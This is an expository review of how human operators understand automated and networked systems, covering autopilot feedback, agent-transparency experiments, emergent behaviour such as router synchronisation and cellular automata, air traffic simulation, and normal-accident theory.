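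One of his examples is the Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. Another crew, in a three-engined aircraft, was luckier. Soon after they levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel in tank three was falling, although he was feeding all the engines from tank two. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting the crew.

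Norman's third example involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the captain did not answer the first officer's warning that the approach was too low. The captain rarely answered, and he was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. Norman took this to show that a silent person can leave a colleague as badly informed as a silent machine can.

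Norman then asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer. The captain is out of the loop in both cases. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably say so, and the crew would start looking for the cause. This is a thought experiment rather than evidence, and the Cape Cod crash shows that colleagues don't always speak up. Norman said he planned to test the idea formally.

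A simplified case shows the value of displaying how hard an autopilot is working. A failing engine produces a turning force f, which the autopilot can oppose with a force of at most m. While f is less than m, the aircraft flies straight and the crew can't detect the fault from its heading. If f grows from zero at a steady rate r, this quiet period lasts for m/r. A more powerful autopilot has a larger m, so it hides the fault for longer and leaves the crew with a bigger one. A display of f/m, the share of the autopilot's strength in use, would start to rise at once. When it reached 50 per cent, the crew would still have half the quiet period left, so a more powerful autopilot would give them more time to find the fault.

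Norman knew that adding information would not be enough, because in both autopilot cases the control wheel had turned in front of the crew and the cue was too subtle. When he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though that officer had read the accident report. Alarms did not solve the problem either, because each instrument had its own threshold and buzzer, and together they produced many unreliable warnings. Norman wanted feedback closer to the conversation of a good crew, but wrote that "we do not yet know how to do it".

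A competent programmer could write a warning for a tilted wheel or a leaking tank. But the next fault would involve a different system, and catching it would take automation that could check its own monitoring and reason about what its readings implied. Norman therefore thought that the automation of his day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence, able to take over from people but not to handle every abnormality or keep people properly informed. He expected either simpler or more intelligent automation to work better. If he was right, operators' understanding need not fall steadily as systems grow more capable, because some of the added capability can be used to explain what the system is doing.

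However, the proposed redesign is weak evidence of a design failure, because nobody yet knew how to build it. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman also drew a different lesson from the same paper. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors grow complacent over hundreds or thousands of uneventful hours. Better feedback would help these supervisors only if they were looking at it.

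### Twenty-six accidents and incidents

Norman chose his examples to make a point. Endsley later sorted a list, published in 2019, of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation by what had gone wrong for the crew. Of these, 58 per cent involved poor situation awareness or an operator out of the loop, 36 per cent difficulty in directing the automation, and 27 per cent confusion about what it was doing. Some cases involved more than one problem.

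She also looked at what contributed to them. The most common factor, in 61 per cent of cases, was highly complex automation logic that did not perform as expected or as the situation required. Mode errors, in which someone selected the wrong mode or accidentally disengaged the system, appeared in 38 per cent, or about ten of the 26 cases. Wrong inputs to the automation appeared in 8 per cent.

Mode errors fit Norman's argument well, because a clearer signal might have alerted the crew. Complex logic fits it less well. A display can show that the aircraft has begun to descend, but the pilot also needs to know which combination of conditions started the descent and what would stop it. If the explanation includes a dozen conditions, better feedback gives her more to read at a bad moment. Simplifying the logic might be the better redesign, even if it makes the system less capable. Endsley's category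 also includes both logic that crews misunderstood and logic that was wrong for the situation, and no display would have corrected the wrong logic.

The percentages cover only flights that went wrong, not those where crews managed equally complex automation without trouble, so they can't show that complexity raises the risk. They also don't show how many of the 26 crews would have recovered with a better display. To learn that, researchers have to change the display without changing the machine.

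### What a transparent display contains

Most of the experiments that do this draw on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An "agent" here is any system that observes its surroundings and adjusts its actions to meet a goal. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains that the model sorts the information an operator might need into three levels. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second gives its reasons, including the constraints it has taken into account. The third gives the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is.

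A display for drone seven might look like this during the evening rush.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. State, goal and plan | Heading north at 61 per cent battery. Delivering to Elm Street by the northern route. |
| 2. Reasons | Another company's drone holds the direct route until 18:09. Waiting would take four minutes longer than the detour. |
| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrival at 18:12 with 44 per cent battery. If the headwind strengthens, arrival could slip to 18:15. |

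With the first line alone, the operator knows the drone has turned, and she may suspect a fault. The second line explains the turn. The third lets her check the drone against its forecast, so she has reason to look again if it has not arrived by 18:15.

*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026), a study of air traffic management for drones, identifies a gap in the model. When automation fails or behaves strangely, operators may want to know how it reached its decision as well as the reason it gives. If the planner sent drone seven north because of an outdated weather file, the table above could still look sensible. Displays of this kind rely on the stated reason being the real one, which is harder to assume with language-model agents.

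Zou and Borst also describe a different approach, ecological interface design, which shows the physical limits on both person and machine. A drone's remaining charge usually appears as a battery symbol, but a designer can instead draw the area the drone can still visit. In still air and at constant speed, a drone with range R left can pass through a point and still reach its landing site if the point's distances from the drone and the site add up to no more than R. Those points fill an ellipse. A route that leaves the ellipse is impossible, and the operator can see this without doing arithmetic or trusting the planner.

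### Experiments with one or a few agents

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's systematic review, the first article in van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, covered 17 controlled experiments on transparency. The overall trend favoured transparency, although results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the new information into the main display. The reviewers concluded that transparency was promising for improving situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored.

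In an Army experiment by Boyce and colleagues, 45 students had only to monitor a small robotic vehicle as it followed a set path across a map. One group saw the vehicle's current status. A second group also saw regions of the map that would help or hinder the vehicle, which served as its reasons. A third group saw all this plus the vehicle's projected status and the uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues predicted that awareness would rise with each addition, but the groups' answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly. Trust rose over the session only in the second group. With 45 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that the extra information was useless. But it gives reason to doubt that showing all three levels of information will reliably produce understanding.

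A more recent Army experiment appears to show outright harm. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once while software took tasks away or gave them back based on an estimate of each aviator's workload. In half the sessions, an extra panel displayed the estimate and the thresholds that triggered a handover. Without the panel, the aviators saw only switches showing which tasks were automated. The experiment also varied who decided on handovers. In voluntary sessions the software suggested each one and the aviator chose whether to accept it, while in forced sessions the software made it automatically. Vogl and colleagues tested awareness partly with SAGAT questions.

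Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload and that aviators had better comprehension and projection without it. They recommended leaving it off by default, but their average scores support only part of these conclusions.

| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | .70 | .85 | .57 | .82 |
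| Projection (0 to 1) | .21 | .36 | .72 | .54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was indeed lower with the panel, mostly in the forced sessions. But projection was much higher with it, the opposite of what the summary reports. Self-rated workload hardly changed. The finding of higher workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, of which aviators' multitasking efficiency differed most. The text says the panel made multitasking less efficient, but average efficiency was higher with the panel (about .80) than without it (.63). Either the averages or the written conclusions are wrong, and until somebody finds the mistake, the study is poor evidence that hiding information helps.

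Choice had a more consistent effect, as aviators understood more when they approved each handover, with or without the panel. The generation effect may have contributed, since one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Sarter and Woods suggested a similar approach, "management by consent", in 1993, but worried that checking every input would add to the work that automation was supposed to reduce.

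Some professionals would rather not see explanations while they are working. Zou and Borst describe ARTIMATION, a European project that offered air traffic controllers three versions of an automated adviser. The first gave only the recommended solution, the second added a map of the options the software had explored, and the third showed a step-by-step preview with alternatives. The controllers preferred the first because they were short of time. They thought the others would be valuable in training, and wanted explanations hidden by default but available on request. In their own survey of controllers and drone experts, Zou and Borst found strong support for transparency, especially when automation fails. In normal operations, respondents generally preferred information about the traffic to information about the algorithm. Operators' preferences about displays are no better a guide to their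 comprehension than their self-ratings are.

Explanations can also encourage people to rely on a machine too much. In one laboratory experiment, access to an agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency while operators had complete information about the task. When the display added information that made the situation ambiguous, they decided faster and performed worse, as though they had stopped checking. Seeing the reasoning also made operators more satisfied with their own performance but did not improve their situation awareness. An explanation that makes an operator more confident but no better informed may be worse than none, because it gives her less reason to check the situation again.

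### When the situation gets harder

The most useful experiment on complexity concerns autonomous ships, which have to avoid collisions with one other ship or many while a supervisor judges whether the planned manoeuvre is sound. According to the thesis, van de Merwe and colleagues first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the job requires, then refined the displays in workshops with five.

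Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested the displays on 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. The navigators interpreted a collision-avoidance system's displays in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which varied in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and the time navigators took to understand the system's decisions and plans.

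More transparency improved awareness without increasing workload, but navigators took longer to understand the decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency.

The one exception was the second of Endsley's levels, understanding what the current state means. At this level, transparency cancelled the effect of complexity, so navigators with the more transparent displays understood the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. This is a statistical interaction, because the more transparent displays reduced the gap in scores between simple and complex traffic rather than raising both equally.

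Greater complexity reduced this one kind of understanding, but a different display removed the loss without any change to the collision-avoidance system, so the loss was a design failure. However, questions about the system's reasoning are easier to answer when the reasoning is on the screen, so part of the gain may come from reading rather than from a better mental model. A stricter test would put a fault in the reasoning and check whether operators noticed it. The study also tested only two levels of complexity, so it cannot show at what level the benefit ends, if it does.

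Results from nuclear control rooms suggest that clearer displays may stop helping when the automation does more of the work. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three simulator experiments. In the first two, displays that showed the automation's activity at the level of individual plant components improved human performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays, and the benefit did not reappear. Endsley has suggested that clear displays might explain why Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear crews lost no awareness as automation increased. The third experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because it also involved automated procedures. But it changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so it cannot establish which change mattered.

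Nobody can yet say what percentage of comprehension displays restore, because no experiment has compared what operators understand with what they would understand under the best possible design. The evidence is best for a supervisor who has one machine to judge and enough time to read the explanation for its actions. The navigators' extra reading time matters more to a pilot with ten drones, because she has to take that time from monitoring the other nine. The display for drone seven also attributes its detour to another company's aircraft, but the information about why that aircraft was there is in that company's computer.

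## Behaviour that arises from interaction between components

If every drone company in the area opened its records, an operator could look up the reason for any drone's detour. She might still not know why traffic thickens over one street every evening, because each record would give the reason for only one drone's detour, not for the combined traffic. Engineers call a pattern like this emergent. The main argument that operators must lose track of capable networks, however good their displays, is based on such patterns. But "emergent" has at least three meanings, and the argument does not work with all of them.

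### Three meanings of "emergent"

In the broadest sense, a property is emergent if it results from the interaction of a system's parts and belongs to the whole system but to none of the parts. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, give the safety of air transport as an example, since no single pilot, aircraft or control tower has it. Such properties can be easy to work out. Where aircraft cross an ocean on parallel routes, analysts can calculate the collision risk from the route layout, the amount of traffic and statistics on how far aircraft stray.

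The philosopher Mark Bedau defined a narrower sense, which he called weak emergence. As Blom and colleagues explain it, a weakly emergent property follows from what the parts do, but their interactions are so entangled that one can derive the property only by simulating the system. Bedau included cases where another derivation exists in principle but nobody can carry it out, and cases where even the simulation would never finish. He reserved "strong emergence" for properties that no simulation could yield, and gave consciousness as his example. He thought strong emergence had poor scientific credentials, so it matters little for drones.

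Other researchers make surprise part of the definition. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence. A designer builds a system by describing local interactions in one language. An observer who fully understands the design then describes the running system in a different language. The behaviour counts as emergent if the observer is surprised because the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to them.

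Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating track that extends in one direction for ever. A wall-following robot whose designer combined wall seeking with obstacle avoidance fails the test, because anyone who knows about both behaviours can predict their combined effect.

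Simulated flocks of birds passed the emergence test when they first appeared in 1987. Ronald and colleagues thought they might no longer pass because the technique had become common in computer graphics, although the birds still followed the same three rules. Bedau left surprise out of his definition because it is subjective, but for operators that subjectivity is useful. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, observed that emergence subsides as engineers gain experience with a process, perhaps over years. If training can remove the surprise, the loss of comprehension was a design failure in the sense defined earlier.

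In slides titled *On Emergent Misbehavior* (2013), the computer scientist John Rushby suggested that most failures blamed on emergence are probably "just unexpected". Engineers may verify every property they thought of but miss one they would have wanted. They may also verify that component A works with B and with C, without considering that a fault in C could disrupt the interaction between A and B. Rushby attributed these failures to ignorance. He added that an emergent property need not be unpredictable, since chemists had working theories long before quantum mechanics explained them. But he accepted that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and more study would not remove that kind of ignorance.

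### Routers that fall into step

One of Rushby's examples is a fault in computer networks whose cause Floyd and Jacobson (1994) traced in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*. Under several protocols of the time, routers, the machines that pass data from one part of a network to another, sent each other updates at regular intervals, such as every 30, 90 or 120 seconds. Each router had its own timer, so designers expected the updates to be spread evenly over time. But in 1988 Floyd and Jacobson found that all the routers on a local network at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory were sending their updates together within hours of a restart.

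The routers became synchronised because each one restarted its timer only after preparing its own update and processing any that arrived in the meantime. In Floyd and Jacobson's simulation, each of these jobs takes 0.11 seconds and the timer runs for 121 seconds on average. If router B's timer runs out while router A is preparing its update, each router has to prepare its own update and process the other's, and both finish 0.22 seconds after A began. They restart their timers at the same instant, so the timers will run out at almost the same time in the next round.

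A cluster of synchronised routers grows because it is slow. In a cluster of five, each router has five jobs per round, so a round lasts about 0.4 seconds longer than a lone router's. The cluster falls a little further behind in every round until its routers are still busy when another router's timer runs out, and that router joins them. A cluster of six drifts faster than a cluster of five.

Small random variations in timing can break up clusters of routers. A cluster loses its earliest member when that router's timer runs out more than 0.11 seconds before the next one. If each timer can run up to r seconds long or short, the chance of this in any round is about (1 − 0.11/2r)^i for a cluster of i routers. With r at 0.1 seconds, the chance is 20 per cent for a pair, 2 per cent for a cluster of five and 0.03 per cent for a cluster of ten, so small clusters break up much sooner than large ones.

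Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router could turn a network that was almost never synchronised into one that almost always was. In their calculations, the threshold was 9 routers when r was 0.11 seconds and 22 when r was 0.3 seconds. They warned that they could explain mathematically why there was a threshold but could not predict exactly where it would be in a real network.

An engineer could inspect any one of these routers and find nothing wrong, because it waits about two minutes, does its jobs and restarts its timer as designed. In a network of twenty, full synchronisation lengthens each round by only about two seconds. Testing a few routers on a bench would not reveal the fault either, because a small group stays below the threshold. The fault is obvious only on a plot of every router's updates against time.

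Floyd and Jacobson's remedy was to make the timers much less regular by drawing each interval at random from between half and one and a half times the average. In the example, r becomes 60.5 seconds, and even a cluster of twenty has a 98 per cent chance of losing its earliest member in any round. The original fault was a design failure, because the routers still learn the same routes and the redesign did not reduce the network's capability.

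Floyd and Jacobson argued that coupled systems have a strong tendency to synchronise, and that changing a deterministic protocol to fix one case of synchronisation is likely to produce another. They had weaker evidence that synchronisation did harm. Data sent to MIT went missing every 90 seconds because routers were busy with updates, but nobody had direct evidence that those updates were synchronised.

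Emergent behaviour can also be simpler than what it replaces. An operator describing twenty unsynchronised routers has to give a separate update time for each. Once the routers have synchronised, she need only say that they all send their updates together about every 123 seconds.

### An argument in four steps

The argument that emergence puts an inherent limit on comprehension goes as follows.

1. Capable networks show emergent behaviour.
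2. Emergent behaviour has no predictive shortcut, so the only way to find out what will happen is to work through every step.
3. An operator needs a shortcut to comprehend a system, because she cannot work through every step herself.
4. Operators therefore cannot comprehend capable networks.

The conclusion follows only if "emergent" means the same thing throughout. In the broad sense, simple and capable networks both have emergent properties, and the ocean crossings show that some of these properties have excellent shortcuts. In Bedau's narrower sense, emergent behaviour has no usable shortcut by definition, but it is not obvious that capable networks must show it.

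Weak emergence depends on how the parts affect one another, and designers have some control over that. Routers with random timers, for example, do the same work as before but affect each other's timing less. On roads, a small increase in traffic near a critical density can make the whole flow collapse. Blom and colleagues write that this is largely absent from air traffic because controllers cap the number of aircraft, though a cap may trade away some capacity. However, when Rushby suggested giving components more autonomy so that they could cope with the unexpected, he warned that intelligent components might then frustrate the goals of the whole system. Capability and weak emergence may often increase together, but an increase in one does not guarantee an increase in the other.

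### A row of cells

The second step of the argument relies on computational irreducibility, which is easiest to see in a cellular automaton. One such automaton is a long row of cells, each black or white. At every tick, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2^8, or 256, such rules. This is one of them, with B for black and W for white.

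| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | BBB | BBW | BWB | BWW | WBB | WBW | WWB | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell at the next tick | B | W | W | B | W | W | B | W |

With black as 1 and white as 0, the bottom row is the binary number 10010010, or 146, so this is rule 146. From a random starting row, it produces a pattern that looks random too. Changing a few cells at the start can produce differences that spread without limit.

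The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour with much less computation than the system itself performs. Finding its state after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computing. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible, and that such systems are common in nature.

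Operators could still forecast an irreducible system by simulating it. Irreducibility means that a computer cannot skip steps, but it can take them much faster than the drones do. If software can simulate the next two minutes of 200 flights in one second, an operator can have a forecast that only simulation could provide. She could then predict what the drones will do without being able to explain it, like the operator who had noticed the six o'clock swing. Her forecast could also easily be wrong, because a slight error in one drone's position or a single unannounced flight might change everything that follows.

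### What coarse-graining restores

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld questioned whether irreducibility matters so much in practice, since people rarely want to know the state of every part. A weather forecaster, for example, doesn't need the position of each air molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for coarse-grained descriptions, which combine several cells into one and ignore some of the differences between them.

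Rule 146 has a simple one. We divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black. The rule table shows that three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one tick earlier. So a solid black stretch loses one cell from each end at every tick, whatever happens around it. We can therefore predict, without running the automaton, that a stretch of 31 cells will be 11 cells wide after 10 ticks and gone after 16.

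Israeli and Goldenfeld required their descriptions to be exact. Let f be the original rule, P the grouping of N cells into one, and g the coarse rule. For every starting row a, they required

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).

Running the original for N ticks and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping the cells first and running the coarse rule g for one tick. For rule 146 with N = 3, a block stays black under g only if it and both its neighbours are black.

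They found at least one such description for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to find one for these rules. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a much faster program and searched every coarse-graining from one of the 256 rules to another, using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, but none for the 16 exceptions, and nobody has proved that those rules have no coarse description at any scale.

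Many of the 240 rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse description can be nearly as complex as the original, so 240 is not a count of unpredictable systems that became predictable. Only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, is known to be undecidable, meaning that no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. One coarse description of rule 110 merges just two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. Another is completely predictable but useless, because it tracks only whether a certain five-cell pattern is present, and that pattern can never arise once the automaton is running.

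An automaton designed by Albert and Culik is a better example. It has 14 colours instead of two and is also undecidable. After filling in the parts of its table that the designers had left open, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a four-colour description in which no cell ever changes. This description tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out everything more complicated. It therefore gives a modest amount of knowledge about a system even though nobody can predict that system's full behaviour.

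Rule 184 comes closest to an operator's problem because it is a crude model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and counted the cars in each pair. Pairs with no cars are empty road, pairs with one are mostly free-flowing traffic, and pairs with two are jams. These three states follow an exact rule, which a traffic manager can use to predict where the jams will be without knowing which cars are in them.

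How predictable a system is therefore depends on what is being predicted. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of a particular cell under rule 146 after a million ticks, but it is easy to work out when a stretch of black cells will disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the choice of description is partly subjective. Observers can choose which aspects of a system interest them, but only some groupings of cells yield a rule that works.

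### When an operator needs the detail

This weakens the second step of the argument but doesn't refute it, because what an operator needs to know depends on her job. An operator who manages a fleet's punctuality may need only the number of drones in each district and how that number is changing, but averages are not enough for one who is responsible for preventing collisions.

Blom and colleagues describe a common error in air traffic control, known as a level bust. A controller tells the pilot of aircraft A to climb to 31,000 feet. The pilot hears 32,000 and enters that in the flight computer. The controller has already assigned 32,000 feet to aircraft B, which is nearby. The controller now expects A to stop at 31,000 feet, while the pilot and the computer are set for 32,000, and neither the controller nor the pilot has any sign of the mismatch. The controller finds out only when A fails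 to level off, with little time left to move B.

A coarse description of the traffic would not reveal this. With twenty aircraft in the area, the error changes their average altitude by 50 feet and does not change their number. Such cases are not rare. In a study of how well different models capture known air traffic hazards, models of undetected disagreements like this one covered 41 per cent of the hazards, more than twice as many as any other type of model.

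The controller needs fine detail here, but the detail is not irreducible. One misheard number explains the whole event, and a display of the altitude entered in each aircraft's computer would have exposed the error. Emergence imposes an inherent limit only if the operator's job depends on fine detail that cannot be worked out by a shortcut. This might happen if a chain of reroutings among 200 drones left one of them short of charge over a school playground. The operator would have to know in advance which drone it would be, and the answer may depend on every adjustment the others made. Even then, she might need only a forecast and a safe place to land it.

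### Simulating air traffic before it exists

Air traffic researchers have used simulation to find emergent behaviour before anyone has to supervise it. They build a model in which pilots, controllers, aircraft and equipment each act on what they perceive, then add random variation and run it many times. Mid-air collisions happen about once in a billion flight hours, so waiting for one to occur would take too long. One technique breaks the event into stages. For example, one simulated flight in a thousand might reach a first stage of danger, one in a thousand of those a second, and one in a thousand of those might end in a collision. The overall risk would then be one in a billion, but no stage would need a billion runs.

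Blom and colleagues discuss a study of a plan for aircraft to taxi across a runway that other aircraft were using for take-off. An alarm would warn the controller of a conflict. Conventional analysis, which sets out possible sequences of events as a tree, suggested that the alarm would greatly reduce the risk, but in simulations it made little difference. The pilots had usually seen the danger and begun to act before the controller could warn them. When they had not, the warning often came too late, or someone responded to it too slowly or wrongly.

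The researchers needed a simulation to discover this, so it looks weakly emergent in practice. Yet the explanation takes only a few sentences, and a controller could learn it in a minute. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because a result that is hard to derive can still be easy to understand once somebody has found it. An operator can use a shortcut that researchers found only after thousands of simulation runs.

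Blom and a colleague also simulated "free flight", in which pilots keep their aircraft apart using onboard software, without a controller directing them. Researchers had argued for years about whether this would be safe in heavy traffic, and trials with real pilots in simulators had not settled the question. In the simulated design, each aircraft broadcasts its planned path, and the aircraft revise their plans until none conflict. A second layer of software makes short-term course changes if something still goes wrong.

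At three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005, simulated aircraft came dangerously close to each other much less often than real ones did in controlled British airspace. The short-term layer coped with leftover conflicts better than its designers had expected. But when the researchers stopped the planning layer from working properly, the steep drop in close encounters disappeared, so neither layer produced the safety alone. The researchers then doubled the traffic to six times the 2005 level and found no sudden breakdown like the one Floyd and Jacobson found in routers.

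These results favour free flight, but the model leaves out any interactions its builders didn't think of, which are the source of Rushby's unexpected failures. The results are also more useful to designers than to operators. A simulation can give the rate of near misses per flight hour, which is a coarse measure, and pilots can learn from it to distrust the short-term layer when the planning layer has failed. But a pilot who sees another aircraft turn towards her still has to work out what it will do next.

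## Tight coupling, added safeguards and failures that operators cannot follow

In the free-flight simulations, a second layer of software handled conflicts the first layer missed, but it gave much less protection once the first had failed. Engineers add such layers to make systems safer. Researchers who study large accidents disagree about whether the layers also make failures harder to follow, and whether better design could prevent that.

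### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. The operators believed that it had shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light went out when the plant sent the command to close, whether or not the valve moved. A reading on another instrument led them to think that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by closing a second valve, and part of the core melted.

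Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling, rather than the operators, who had acted sensibly on what they could see.

He calls interactions linear when they follow an expected sequence or are easy to see even though nobody planned them. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or unexpected sequences that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". They are common where one part serves several functions, unrelated parts sit close together, or operators have to infer a quantity from indirect signs, as they did with the valve light.

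Parts of a system are tightly coupled when a disturbance in one can spread to others before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there is little spare time or material to absorb a mistake. Perrow thought people could manage either complexity or tight coupling alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem with one course can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures follow a few familiar paths. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

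He called accidents in such plants inevitable because parts will sometimes fail and designers cannot examine every combination of failures. A system of 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. Tight coupling then leaves operators no time to work out an unfamiliar combination of failures as it unfolds. More safety equipment may not help, because it adds more parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had fitted as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

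The plant's complexity requires operators who can investigate and improvise on the spot, but its tight coupling requires them to immediately obey procedures written in advance. Perrow doubted that any organisation could meet both requirements.

He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often. He thought most accidents had simpler causes. He allowed that some industries could loosen their coupling or simplify their interactions, but he recommended abandoning nuclear power because he believed its dangers were part of the technology. He thought operators of nuclear plants faced an inherent limit, in the sense used earlier.

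### What would count against the theory

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to falsify. A supporter can attribute an accident at a complicated plant to complexity and tight coupling, but can also say of a similar plant that has run safely for forty years that its accident hasn't happened yet.

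Hopkins also thought the theory covered very few accidents, and he later questioned whether Three Mile Island was one of them. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors described the problem in a memo and urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. On this reading, people could have understood the accident in advance, and it resulted from a management failure that a company can correct.

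The best reply comes from case studies that the political scientist Scott Sagan had published six years earlier in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons command as a hard case for Perrow's theory because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In its records, Sagan found incidents in which the safeguards had created the danger instead of catching errors as their designers had hoped.

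In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth mistook what was apparently a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was patrolling there so that, if the station went silent, its crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the station, this backup would have caused the silence its crew was there to investigate.

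Records of these cases could contradict one part of Perrow's theory, the claim that safeguards interact in ways their designers did not foresee. The cases do not answer the objection about measurement. None of the incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, so a defender of the safeguards can count each one as a success. A stricter test would score many systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then compare their accident rates.

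### Robust yet fragile

Perrow treated complexity as a property of certain technologies. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) asked where it comes from. They argued that a system usually needs only a small fraction of its complexity to work under ideal conditions, and that most of the rest keeps it working when parts wear out, the surroundings change or the system grows.

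A property of a system is robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances. Anyone who uses the word has to specify the system, the property, the disturbances and how to measure whether the property has stayed the same. Calling a whole system "robust" is therefore vague. A drone fleet's punctuality may be robust to the loss of any one aircraft but fragile to an error in the map that all the aircraft share.

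Alderson and Doyle describe complexity as growing in a cycle, which they call the "RYF complexity spiral", for "robust yet fragile". When a disturbance exposes a weakness, designers add a mechanism to deal with it. The mechanism makes new uses possible but also makes the system fragile in a new way, often to a disturbance that nobody has met before. When that disturbance arrives, designers add another mechanism. Alderson and Doyle regard automated control as the spiral's main source, because the controls that protect a system in normal conditions can do extreme harm if they fail or an attacker takes them over.

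One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. A software error crashed the main flight computer, and the rocket switched to its backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no purpose at that stage of the flight.

The backup added little protection because both computers ran the same software. If each computer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight, both fail once in a million flights. If their shared software also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10,000. A third computer running the same code would hardly reduce it.

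Alderson and Doyle attribute the problem to a system's architecture, meaning its layers and the protocols, or rules, for how its parts may connect. Engineered networks have diverse parts and a structure so specialised that a small random rearrangement usually ruins it. Alderson and Doyle therefore criticise a popular school of complexity science that studies surprising behaviour in large numbers of similar parts with largely random connections. Good protocols restrict a few things and so leave designers free to change the rest. Engineers chose the architecture of a fragile network and could have chosen another, so Alderson and Doyle treat managing the spiral, or ideally preventing it, as an engineering problem.

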